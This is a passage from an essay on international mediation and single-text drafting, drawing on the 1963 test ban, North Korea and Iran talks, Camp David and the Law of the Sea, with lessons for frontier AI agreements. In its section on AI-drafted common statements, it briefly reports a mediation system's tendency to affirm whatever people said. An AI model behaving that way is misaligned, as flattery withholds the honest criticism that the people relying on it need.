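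The American demand for inspections was based partly on a mistake. A US Air Force office had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, which made more inspections seem necessary. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. A mediator with its own seismologists might have found it sooner.

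The two governments also understood the American offer differently. Khrushchev believed the Americans would accept two to four inspections, and he persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three on that basis. In a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, he attributed the figure to a conversation between Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Kennedy answered that Dean had said eight to ten. Another Soviet contact blamed Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. When Kennedy asked for more than three, Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked", according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*.

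### Norman Cousins

The editor in that title was Norman Cousins, who ran the American magazine *Saturday Review* and co-chaired the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, which campaigned against nuclear tests. Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963* describes his two missions. Pope John XXIII wanted better relations with Moscow and asked Cousins to see Khrushchev. Before leaving, Cousins met Kennedy, who asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as a route to them. Cousins spent more than three hours with Khrushchev in December 1962. Five days later Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about the test ban.

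After the quarrel over numbers, Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, turned to Cousins again. Cousins talked with Khrushchev for six hours in April 1963 and found him angry and suspicious. Khrushchev eventually accepted that the dispute had been "an honest misunderstanding", but said that the next move was up to Kennedy. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a dramatic speech about peace and wrote a draft, which Kennedy's speechwriter used for the president's June address.

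American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in mid-July 1963 and finished the text of the test ban treaty on 25 July. It was signed on 5 August. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own instruments. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they could not agree how to check, so the treaty needed no inspectors on site. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers went on developing weapons through underground tests.

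Wittner thinks Cousins played a critical role. He cites Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who thought the April meeting "helped to make history". He also cites Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy aide, who doubted the State Department would ever have proposed such a speech. Rusk's memorandum confirms that Cousins had real access and brought back useful information about Soviet resentment.

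There are good reasons to think Cousins mattered less than this. Wittner's account of what Khrushchev said comes from Cousins's own memoir. Kennedy and Macmillan were also writing to Khrushchev directly, including a joint letter of 15 April 1963 (US State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). Burr and Montford credit such secret messages and Kennedy's speech with breaking the deadlock. The United States had already proposed a ban that exempted underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev still rejected one after Cousins's April visit. Khrushchev had other reasons to change his mind, such as the fright of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 and his worsening quarrel with China. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator in Moscow, believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China.

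Cousins therefore probably changed the timing and the mood more than the terms, mainly through the speech. Khrushchev's reaction to him in April also fits Kydd's theory of who can reassure a suspicious rival, because Cousins so obviously wanted a test ban that his word alone could not prove American sincerity. Khrushchev listened, accepted the point about the misunderstanding, and asked for something from Kennedy himself.

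### North Korea: a chair with leverage

China, unlike the eight countries of 1962, had power over at least one of the parties when it began to mediate over North Korea, because it supplied most of that country's fuel and much of its food. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, which can be used in bombs. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. It wanted to deal with the United States alone, while the Bush administration insisted on including North Korea's neighbours. China found a format both would accept and in August 2003 hosted the first round of the Six-Party Talks, which also included South Korea, Japan and Russia.

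Chinese diplomats chaired the talks and wrote the drafts. In the fourth round, in the summer of 2005, they revised their text in response to objections, then presented a fifth draft as final. American officials said at the time that China had made clear it would blame the United States if the talks failed. All six governments accepted the joint statement on 19 September 2005.

North Korea promised in the statement to abandon "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs" and to return to the treaty and to international inspection. The United States declared that it had no intention of attacking. The parties would proceed "commitment for commitment, action for action". They postponed most of what would have made this a working agreement:

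- They set no timetable and did not say who would act first.
- They agreed that disarmament should be verifiable, but not who would inspect, where, or by what methods.
- They did not mention uranium enrichment by name, although the accusation about it had started the crisis.
- They would discuss giving North Korea a nuclear power reactor "at an appropriate time".

Within a day, the two sides disagreed about what the last phrase meant. The chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, said the appropriate time would come after North Korea had disarmed and inspectors had confirmed it. North Korea said it would not disarm until it had the reactor. As in 1962, the drafters had used an ambiguous phrase to obtain consent, but this time both sides announced their interpretations immediately.

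A separate dispute then stopped the talks for about a year. The US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, which made all parties more willing to deal, and in 2007 they agreed on smaller exchanges. North Korea shut down its reactor at Yongbyon and began to disable it in return for fuel oil and political concessions. In June 2008 it gave China a declaration of its nuclear activities and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

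The next step was to check the declaration. North Korea accepted visits to declared sites, a review of documents and interviews with technicians. The United States also wanted to take samples of soil and nuclear waste, because laboratories could use them to estimate how much plutonium the reactor had produced, and so roughly how many bombs North Korea might have. Hill visited Pyongyang in October 2008 and came back with what he regarded as an oral understanding that included sampling. Washington then removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. In November North Korea denied having agreed to samples. In December China circulated a draft verification protocol, but North Korea would not agree in writing to sampling, and the round ended without agreement. In April 2009 North Korea said it would never return to the talks.

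China's 2005 text secured a broad promise of disarmament that the parties could not have reached alone, and the later exchanges stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for a while. But North Korea had the same reason as Khrushchev to fear inspectors, who would have measured its strength. China used enough leverage to bring North Korea to the talks but not enough to make it accept sampling, probably because China feared a collapse on its border more than a small nuclear arsenal.

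Twice in these cases, an important number or promise existed only in negotiators' memories of a conversation. A mediator could easily have reduced that problem by writing down the offer and having both sides confirm it. In 2008 this would have exposed the disagreement earlier but not resolved it.

### Iran: Oman's channel and Europe's final text

The United States and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1980, and politicians in both countries have attacked colleagues who proposed direct talks. In 2012 Sultan Qaboos of Oman arranged secret meetings between American and Iranian officials in his capital, Muscat. The talks became more productive in 2013, after Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned for relief from sanctions. The officials prepared much of the interim agreement that Iran reached with six powers in November 2013. The full nuclear deal followed in July 2015.

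Oman mostly introduced the two sides and kept their contacts secret. The terms changed because the Obama administration became willing to accept some uranium enrichment in Iran under strict limits, and because the new Iranian government badly wanted a deal. The Omani channel was probably still valuable, because direct talks were politically very hard for both governments. For the same reason, Fey and Ramsay's result about messengers does not apply.

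Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. When talks on restoring it began in Vienna in 2021, Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, so European Union officials carried messages between them and maintained the draft agreement. On 8 August 2022 the EU circulated what its foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, called a "final text", and asked each side for a political decision. Iran replied with comments, the United States responded to them, and by September Western governments thought the talks were going backwards.

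Two of the remaining disputes lay outside the EU's control. The first was a commitment problem, because Iran wanted an assurance that the next American president would not abandon the deal again, and President Biden could not give one. Iran also wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, to close an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. The EU could not offer to end that investigation on the agency's behalf. It also could not penalise Iran or the United States for treating the final text as another draft.

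Oman mediated again from April 2025, but five rounds of talks stalled over whether Iran could enrich uranium at all. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the sixth round was due, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Further diplomacy followed, but the United States and Israel began a larger war on 28 February 2026.

### How Pakistan and Qatar got a signature

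Iran fired on Gulf countries early in the war, after which Oman and Qatar could no longer act as mediators. Pakistan replaced them. Ahmed, Sewell and colleagues (2026), in *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the US-Iran deal*, reconstruct the mediation from interviews with officials. Pakistan had mediated few disputes of this size, but it borders Iran and had good relations with both the US and Iranian governments, and its army chief, Asim Munir, could call Trump directly. Its team relayed messages over a secure system, and its staff faced life imprisonment for leaks. The two sides reached a truce in April and met in Islamabad. Trump later said he had agreed to the ceasefire as a favour to Pakistan.

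Qatar joined in mid-May, at the request of both sides, when the truce was failing. Iran wanted to postpone any discussion of its highly enriched uranium, but the mediators persuaded it to promise in the draft to dilute the stockpile. In return, the United States promised to waive sanctions on oil sales and gradually release Iranian assets. Iran had also demanded at least $500 billion in reparations, but settled for $300 billion in pledged investments, which depended on a final deal and had no clear source.

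On 11 June, as the two countries exchanged strikes, Trump threatened to hit Iran "VERY HARD TONIGHT". A plane carrying Qatari mediators was stuck on the runway in Tehran after a night of talks. The emir of Qatar called Trump, told him a deal was close, and asked him to wait. Trump cancelled the strikes. Qatar had a motive to exaggerate, since more fighting could have brought more missiles down on it, and Kydd's argument suggests that Trump should have discounted what the emir told him. But Qatar's mediators had just come from the talks, so it also had current information about Iran's position.

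Trump announced on 13 June that the parties would sign the next day. Israel struck Beirut on 14 June, although Iran had made a ceasefire in Lebanon one of its main conditions. The Qataris persuaded Iran not to retaliate, and the parties signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. The memorandum was meant to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, and to lift the American blockade of Iran. It also gave the two sides 60 days to negotiate a broader nuclear agreement. At Iran's demand, it included a pledge to ensure Lebanon's sovereignty and territorial integrity. Iran took this to mean that Israel had to withdraw, which Israel refused to do.

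The memorandum was short-lived. Iran and the United States met in Switzerland on 21 June, and Iran agreed to invite UN inspectors to its nuclear facilities. Soon afterwards the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, resumed attacks on ships, and the memorandum collapsed (Ravid, 2026, *Vance leads behind-the-scenes push for new Iran deal*). By 29 June the two countries had traded strikes again and agreed to another halt (Schroppe, 2026, *US and Iran to cease strikes and discuss Strait of Hormuz*).

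The mediators had done well with the negotiators. But the agreement also depended on Israel, which had not signed it, and on Revolutionary Guard commanders, who had their own view of Iran's interests. An AI agreement between two governments could have a similar weakness if it did not effectively bind the labs.

### The seven-day draft and what followed

After further talks at the UN in September, Qatar tried a more cautious approach. On 25 October its mediators gave Iran a draft with a seven-day timeline, in which each side would take confidence-building steps every day, with several countries acting as guarantors, according to Reuters' *Qatari mediators present Iran with new deal to end the war* (2026). Under this design, neither side has to concede much before seeing whether the other does its part. If Iran stopped on the third day, the United States would have lost only three days' worth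 of concessions. The guarantors were meant to address the commitment problem, but it is hard to see which countries could punish the United States for breaking its word.

The official who described the draft expected Iran to reply within days and thought the timeline could begin in early November, but it did not. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had written to Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, proposing direct negotiations, and spoke to the mediators almost daily. They discussed a technical meeting, but it had not taken place by 6 November, and people involved told Ravid that progress was very slow.

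Later in November, officials described a different Qatari text, a proposed interim agreement. Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026) gives its terms. The United States would lift its blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would admit IAEA inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the Strait of Hormuz under an arrangement it had made with Oman, and nuclear talks would follow. The United States objected to that arrangement. Iran was studying the proposal, and the White House had not responded.

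American interest in a deal was also uncertain. After the Republicans' heavy losses in the November elections, Trump told Vance that the administration did not need an agreement with Iran, according to the Associated Press' *Vance and Rubio meet with Qatari PM as uncertainty mounts* (2026). He said publicly that Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him. A government that thinks it can live comfortably without a deal is not in a hurting stalemate, however active the mediators are.

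On 3 December Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to make sure they were giving Iran the same message. *Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials to coordinate Iran outreach* (Ravid, 2026) explains that this was necessary because Qatar mostly spoke to Iran's civilian leaders, while the United Arab Emirates had opened its own line to the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Extra channels gave the Americans access to more of Iran's decision-makers but also increased the risk of confusion.

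No direct talks were planned at that point. Iran wanted the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before they met, and the Americans would not make concessions to get a meeting. Trump had said he would decide nothing before the new year. Pakistan's prime minister offered to host both sides in Islamabad on 4 December. Two days later Al Bayan's *باكستان وقطر تنقّبان عن اتفاق سريع بين أمريكا وإيران* (2026) reported that Pakistan and Qatar were still looking for a quick deal, and that Washington did not rule out contact with the Revolutionary Guards. The mediation has produced a truce, a memorandum that soon collapsed and at least two further drafts, but no lasting settlement.

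### What the superpowers agreed without a mediator

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main nuclear arms agreements directly. Finland, Austria and Switzerland hosted the talks, which is good offices rather than mediation.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles | Its own satellites and other instruments |
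| INF Treaty (1987) | Eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The same, plus exchanges of data and inspectors on site |
| START I (1991) | Cut long-range nuclear weapons and the missiles and bombers that carry them | The same, with more kinds of inspection |

These agreements were more ambitious than anything mediators obtained over the same technology. In SALT I the parties avoided the old dispute over inspectors by limiting things that satellites could count, such as missile silos and submarines. Inspectors came later, when Mikhail Gorbachev decided that Soviet secrecy was doing more harm than good, and no third party had found a better formula in the meantime. The 1963 treaty partly belongs in this group, because the three nuclear powers wrote it themselves, in less than two weeks, once Khrushchev had agreed to leave out underground tests.

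Governments are more likely to call for a mediator when they cannot talk to each other, so weaker results from mediated talks do not show that mediators are useless. The superpowers had embassies, regular summits and, from 1963, a hotline. They also had nuclear forces large enough to convince both that neither could win an arms race outright. The United States and Iran had none of these advantages, so it is unsurprising that their mediated agreements were fewer and weaker.

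The comparison shows that two hostile great powers can agree on verifiable limits without a mediator. The United States and China are more like the superpowers than like the United States and Iran, because they have embassies, hold summits and have agreed to a dialogue on AI. If those talks fail, the lack of a mediator is unlikely to be the main reason. A third party would be more useful if it did something the two governments could not easily do themselves, such as supplying technical findings that both trusted or drafting terms that neither wanted to propose first.

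## Single-text drafting: how it works and when it fails

In single-text drafting, both sides work from one draft that neither of them wrote. Negotiators usually start instead with a paper from each side and bargain toward the middle. Roger Fisher, the Harvard law professor who made the method famous, credited it to his colleague Louis Sohn. The method gives a mediator without leverage something useful to do, but it also gives whoever controls the draft considerable influence over the result.

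### The procedure

The holder of the text has no authority to commit anyone. Fisher (1987), in *Negotiating with the Russians and Your Spouse*, compared the job to that of a young executive who takes a draft round every department of a company and asks what is wrong with it and whose interests it fails to protect. That talk and *Getting to Yes*, the 1981 book he wrote with William Ury, together give five steps:

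1. The holder asks each side about its interests, meaning the reasons behind its demands. Fisher liked to tell of two sisters who quarrel over an orange and cut it in half, although one wants only the fruit and the other only the peel.
2. The holder writes a rough draft to which nobody is committed.
3. Each side criticises the draft. The holder does not ask whether they would accept it or what they would give up for it.
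4. The holder revises the draft and goes round again, until there seems to be nothing left to improve.
5. The holder asks both sides for one yes or no to the whole text. Each yes counts only if the other side also says yes.

The holder of the draft avoids asking for concessions because they are hard to take back. If a state offers to admit ten inspectors and the talks then fail, its rival will treat ten as the starting point next time. The state gives away less by complaining that somebody else's draft would let inspectors see too much. Fisher called this separating inventing from deciding. He wanted American and Soviet negotiators to try it on missile defence. Instead of reading out positions to each other, they could have worked out three to five possible lines between permitted research and forbidden deployment, and left their leaders to choose.

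In a rolling text, by contrast, every party may insert its own wording, and disputed words stay in brackets until someone withdraws them. Governments like this because nobody can remove their language without their consent. But brackets tend to accumulate, since inserting one is easy and a government that withdraws one expects something in return. Ten disputed passages with two versions each make 1,024 possible treaties, and it is hard to tell which a government would sign. In *Negotiating by Consensus*, Buzan (1981) thinks the vital function of a single text is to move states away from their starting positions towards a common one, even though the text commits nobody.

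### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. State A makes the best AI chips and restricts their export, and state B wants to buy them. A wants a high compute cap, inspectors who can go anywhere and read code, and no easing of the export restrictions. B wants a low cap, no inspectors and the restrictions lifted completely. The points measure how much better or worse off a package would leave each state than no deal, so a state will accept any package worth more than zero to it.

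| Package | Compute cap | Inspector access | Chip export relief | Total for A | Total for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting halfway | Midway (A +5, B +10) | Half the access A wants (A +15, B −20) | Half (A −15, B +15) | 5 | 5 |
| Draft 1 | Midway (A +5, B +10) | Full, including code (A +30, B −40) | Full (A −30, B +30) | 5 | 0 |
| Draft 2 | Midway (A +5, B +10) | Counting chips and reading power meters only (A +25, B −10) | Full (A −30, B +30) | 0 | 30 |
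| Draft 3 | Midway (A +5, B +10) | Counting chips and reading power meters only (A +25, B −10) | Only for chips sent to inspected sites (A −10, B +25) | 20 | 25 |

If the two states trade concessions until they meet halfway on each issue, both gain, but only 10 points in total. The first draft is no better, but B's criticism of it shows that B fears inspectors who read code could copy its algorithms. A mostly wants to know how many chips B is running, so the second draft keeps inspectors away from the code. A loses 5 points from this change and B gains 30. A then objects that B could send its new chips to a hidden site, so the third draft allows exports only to sites that inspectors visit. Under this draft, the two states gain 45 points in total.

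The second draft was worse for A than the first. In ordinary bargaining, A's negotiators would have had to reject it or defend the concession at home, but in single-text drafting they only had to explain what was wrong with it.

The method doesn't stop a state from exaggerating. B could pretend that even chip-counting would hurt it badly, hoping to get a lower cap as compensation. A holder who knows only what the parties say cannot check such a claim, like the go-between in Fey and Ramsay's theorem. The method still helps in this example because the third draft contains terms that neither state had thought of.

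Suppose A's government becomes confident that it can win the race safely, so that no deal is worth 50 points to A instead of zero. Moving the cap only shifts points between the two states, and no combination of the terms in the table is worth more than 45 to them together. Any text worth more than 50 to A would therefore leave B worse off than no deal, so the holder can't write a draft that both would sign.

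### Camp David, 1978

In September 1978 President Jimmy Carter invited Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David. Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula, the West Bank and Gaza since 1967. The Harvard Crimson traces the drafting method to a tennis match on Martha's Vineyard, when the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, asked Fisher how he would solve the conflict. Fisher later urged the American team to start with one conciliatory draft instead of two opposed ones.

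Carter first tried bringing Sadat and Begin together. Sadat presented a harsh Egyptian proposal, Begin wanted to refute it point by point, and after two days Carter kept them apart. His team then wrote its own draft, and the US State Department's *Draft Summary of Meetings* records how it passed between the delegations. The Americans gave it to the Israelis on 10 September, argued over it with them until three in the morning, and revised it before Carter went through it with Sadat. The Egyptian delegation saw the revision as a retreat from earlier American positions and submitted written comments the next day.

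This was close to Fisher's procedure, and it stalled. *Camp David Negotiations* (Eilts, Lewis and colleagues, 1994) records the recollections of several American participants. Samuel Lewis, then ambassador to Israel, thought the technique was excellent but could not resolve the basic disagreement. Begin was convinced that Israel should never leave the West Bank and Gaza, while Sadat needed some commitment in principle to withdrawal. So Carter had each leader name a senior aide to draft with Carter himself. On 13 September he spent about eleven hours with Aharon Barak of Israel and Osama el-Baz of Egypt, and each aide then had to persuade his own leader to accept the result. Begin trusted Barak as a jurist and accepted language from him that he would have refused from Carter or Sadat.

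On 15 September Sadat decided to go home. According to the State Department summary, he was reluctant to sign a text if Begin did not sign it too, because Israel could later use it as the basis for further compromises. Fisher's last step, in which neither side's yes counts unless the other also says yes, is meant to remove that risk. Carter persuaded Sadat to stay for two more days.

Fisher and Ury count about 23 drafts in thirteen days. Quandt (2019), in *Reflections on Camp David at 40*, who was on the American team, remembers some twenty versions of the broader framework alone. By then the Americans had split their text in two, because Begin would not accept a single document that covered both Sinai and the Palestinians. The framework on Sinai was fairly precise. Israel would withdraw, Egypt would make peace, and the two signed a treaty in March 1979 that has lasted for decades. The other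 framework was vague, or silent, wherever the two sides disagreed most:

- **Withdrawal.** Egypt wanted the text to mention Israel's duty to withdraw from occupied territory, as it understood UN Resolution 242. The final wording made the resolution's principles a basis for negotiations without listing withdrawal among them.
- **Self-determination.** Egypt wanted an explicit Palestinian right. It got language implying that Palestinians would have a role in determining their own future.
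- **Jerusalem.** The leaders left it out and put their positions in separate letters to Carter. Begin's, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Letters Accompanying the Documents Agreed at the Camp David Meeting*, called the city indivisible and the capital of Israel.
- **New settlements in the West Bank.** Carter thought Begin had promised to stop building them for about a year. Begin's letter offered three months. Carter asked for a new letter, but the leaders signed the accords before it came, and the next day Begin sent the same one again.

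Quandt describes the broader framework as "virtually incomprehensible language designed to disguise the profound differences" between the delegations. He now thinks the Americans should have settled for peace between Egypt and Israel, with a line in the preamble about a wider peace. The later talks on Palestinian autonomy failed, and clearer wording would probably not have saved them, since Begin had no intention of giving up the West Bank.

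Camp David makes single-text drafting look more effective than it is, because the mediator who controlled the draft was the president of the United States. Carter could offer Israel military equipment and warn both leaders about the consequences of failure. Sadat trusted him enough to accept concessions over which his own foreign minister resigned. A chair without those advantages could have written the same 23 drafts without getting either leader to sign.

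### The Law of the Sea, 1975–1982

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea was a harder test of single-text drafting. About 140 states took part in its 1975 session, and its officers had little to offer or threaten. The states wanted one treaty to cover territorial waters, fishing, navigation, pollution and mining on the deep seabed. The 1974 session had produced many speeches and a paper listing alternatives on the main issues. In Geneva in 1975, the conference's president, Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the chairs of the three main committees each to write a single text on their committee's subjects.

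This "informal single negotiating text" was not binding, and delegates were free to propose changes. But *The Third United Nations Law of the Sea Conference* (1976), a report by outside advisers to the US government, notes that first drafts often "take on a life of their own". Delegates come to assume they agree on whatever is in the draft unless someone objects strongly. They then spend their time on fine points of wording, and large changes become steadily harder.

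On most subjects the chairs wrote down compromises that informal groups had already worked out, such as a 12-mile territorial sea and a 200-mile economic zone. But on mining, industrial countries wanted guaranteed access to the metal-rich nodules on the ocean floor, while the Group of 77, by then over a hundred developing countries, wanted an international authority to control the mining and do it directly. Christopher Pinto of Sri Lanka had been drafting a compromise, but the committee's chair, Paul Engo of Cameroon, issued a text much closer to the Group of 77's position.

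*The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (Stevenson and Oxman, 1975), written by two members of the US delegation, compares the two versions. Engo's text reserved six of the 36 seats on the authority's council for countries with a large stake in seabed mining or the minerals it would yield, and required a majority of two-thirds plus one for important decisions. Pinto's text gave leading industrial countries nine seats and required a three-quarters majority. If all 36 council members vote, the six countries in Engo's text would need six allies to block a decision, while the nine in Pinto's would need only one.

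Accounts differ on how this happened. According to the advisers' report, Engo extensively rewrote Pinto's draft. Stevenson and Oxman emphasise that the deadline passed before Pinto could submit the version that reflected his consultations. The conference distributed the texts on the last day of the session, too late to debate them.

Engo did something similar in 1977. Jens Evensen of Norway had spent weeks brokering a compromise on mining, and Engo altered it before it went into the conference's new composite text. Elliot Richardson, who led the US delegation, called the result fundamentally unacceptable. The following year the conference barred its chairs from revising the text on their own initiative unless the full conference found that a change would substantially improve the prospects for consensus.

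Further revisions in 1979 and 1980 brought the mining rules somewhat closer to what the industrial countries wanted and let companies mine alongside the international authority. Then Ronald Reagan became president and ordered a review of the whole draft. His administration asked for large changes and got few of them. In April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and refused to sign, because of the mining rules.

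Washington refused the treaty over its mining rules, the subject on which the drafter had gone furthest beyond what the parties had agreed. The bias in the 1975 text was not the only cause, because the terms had changed a great deal by then and the Carter administration had come close to accepting them. Most industrial countries stayed out until a separate agreement rewrote the mining rules in 1994, and the US Senate has never approved the convention.

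### Three chairs' drafts in arms control

Arms control negotiators in Geneva have often worked on a rolling text for years and then let the chair replace it with a clean draft. Three chairs produced such drafts within a decade, and each draft needed consensus, so a single state could block it.

| Negotiation | Chair who wrote the draft | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Adolf von Wagner of Germany, 1992 | Accepted by consensus; in force since 1997 |
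| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, 1996 | India blocked it; the UN General Assembly adopted it anyway; never in force |
| Protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention | Tibor Tóth of Hungary, 2001 | The United States rejected it and the talks collapsed |

**Chemical weapons.** Von Wagner was lucky in his timing. The Cold War was over, the Gulf War had drawn attention to Iraq's chemical weapons, and the United States had dropped its demand to keep a small stockpile until other countries joined. In March 1992 Australia proposed a complete draft treaty without brackets, to show that one was possible. Von Wagner wrote his own draft soon afterwards and revised it over the summer.

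The hardest question was whether inspectors could visit, at short notice, sites that a state had not declared. The final text allowed this but let the host cover sensitive equipment and take up to 108 hours to let inspectors in. Some developing countries also complained that they would have to accept inspections and still face controls on chemical imports. A group of exporting countries promised, in a statement outside the treaty, to review those controls for states that complied. This was much like the trade in the invented example, but the exporters kept their controls after the treaty took effect, which Iran and others resented.

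In the nuclear test ban talks, Ramaker inherited a rolling text with more than a thousand brackets. He issued a clean draft in May 1996 and a revised one in June. After that he changed little except the number of votes needed to order an on-site inspection, which China and the United States settled between themselves at 30 out of 51.

Ramaker could not satisfy both India and the nuclear powers. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament, which they refused to do. Britain, Russia and China wanted the treaty to take effect only after India, Pakistan and Israel had joined. His June draft therefore required 44 named states, including India, to ratify the treaty before it took effect. India considered this coercion and blocked the text in August.

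Australia took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and won by 158 votes to 3. That bypassed India's veto in Geneva, but India could still keep the treaty from entering into force, because the text required ratification by 44 listed states, including India. The United States and China have not ratified it either, though both have signed.

**Biological weapons.** Tóth's composite text of March 2001, about 200 pages long, kept the wording that states had already agreed and offered compromises on the rest. Many governments were ready to finish the talks on that basis. In July the new George W. Bush administration said it could not support the text even with changes. It argued that the proposed visits would not catch a determined violator but might expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. If it believed this, Tóth could not have changed its mind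 by redrafting.

All three chairs were experienced diplomats using much the same technique, so drafting skill probably does not explain the different results. Von Wagner wrote his text when the key governments already preferred a treaty to none. Ramaker had to choose between incompatible demands, and Tóth needed the consent of a government that preferred no deal.

The United States turned against both the Law of the Sea text and Tóth's protocol within months of a change of president. A new government has not helped criticize and revise the text, so it may not see why the text is worth defending. Talks on frontier AI could easily last long enough to have the same problem.

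### How much the drafter decides

In the invented example, the third draft set the compute cap midway between the two states' preferred caps. With A's preferred cap, the package would have been worth 30 points to A and 15 to B, and with B's, 10 to A and 35 to B. Both states would prefer any of these texts to no deal, so the holder effectively decides who gets 20 of the 45 points.

Parties can limit the drafter's power by refusing the final text, putting forward a complete draft of their own, as Australia did in 1992, or restricting revisions, as the Law of the Sea conference did in 1978. Refusal is the crudest option because it also discards the parts everyone liked. Environmental negotiators have struggled with the same problem over Mostafa Tolba's 1987 draft in the ozone talks and the chairs' texts in the climate talks.

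Another objection is that a single text hides disagreement. In a rolling text, brackets mark what is still in dispute. A drafter who wants agreement has a reason to replace the brackets with a vague phrase that can satisfy two opposite criticisms. Buzan collects examples of ambiguous results from negotiations by consensus. A 1958 convention let coastal states claim the seabed down to a depth of 200 metres or as far out as anyone could exploit it, so the limit moved whenever drilling technology improved. An AI limit defined by what developers could feasibly test would have a similar flaw.

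In his 1987 talk, Fisher warned against promises to use military devices "appropriately" and asked instead for a line that was "militarily significant, scientifically valid, practical and reasonably verifiable". But Camp David suggests that a drafter under pressure will not always insist on such a line.

Leaving something vague can be sensible. Egypt and Israel would probably have had no treaty if they had insisted on settling Jerusalem first. Vagueness does more harm in a limit that somebody has to check, because inspectors cannot enforce a sentence that the parties read differently. A drafter could look for this problem before asking for final agreement by giving both sides the same hypothetical cases and comparing their answers.

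### Common statements drafted by AI

Researchers have begun to automate the cycle of draft, criticism and revision. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, the Habermas Machine. One language model wrote candidate group statements from participants' opinions on political questions, and another predicted which statements they would endorse. The participants criticised the result and the system revised it. In the study of 5,734 participants, groups often moved closer to agreement. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The AI's statements presented the majority's position better, but the two did not differ significantly in how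 well they included the minority's.

Later work has come a little closer to diplomacy. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used AI to help more than a hundred Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders write joint statements in 2024, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the statements. But these people already worked for peace, and their agreement bound no government. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested only the preparation stage, in which a mediator talks to one party alone. Their system was broadly comparable to professional mediators, judging by participants' own reports. For the second study, they had to curb the system's tendency to affirm whatever people said, which would hinder a drafter looking for honest criticism.

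*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) looks for packages of clauses that both sides might accept, which is closer to the holder's real problem. It estimates support for each clause from published polls of Israelis and Palestinians. Nobody has yet used the results in a negotiation, and polls measure public opinion, which may be quite different from what leaders would sign.

An AI drafter could also hide disagreement, especially if its designers reward it only for approval. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) proposes that such a system could also write that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the next round of talks an agenda.

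In negotiations between states, AI would probably be most useful in the inventing stage, where it could produce and compare many more packages than a human team. But choosing the final text would raise the old question of who controls the draft. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the argument that a system's training data and its definition of success reflect judgements about what a good agreement looks like. The United States and China would both want to know whose judgements those were, particularly if the model came from an American or Chinese lab that the agreement was meant to restrain.

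## The ozone talks: a mediator who drafted and dealt with industry

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying it. Manufacturers used these cheap, stable chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to wash computer chips. In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who ran the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), mediated the talks. He wrote a draft, as the Law of the Sea chairs had done, but he also dealt directly with the companies that the treaty would restrict. A mediator in talks on frontier AI would probably have to deal directly with the labs too.

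### What the workshops settled

The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to share research on the ozone layer, but not to cut the chemicals that damage it. They had tried to agree on limits too, but failed. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in most spray cans, which the United States had imposed at home in 1978. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity, which it already had in place. Richard Benedick, who became the chief American negotiator, later paraphrased both sides as saying, "I've done this to protect the ozone layer, why don't you do the same?" (UNEP, *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop*, 1986).

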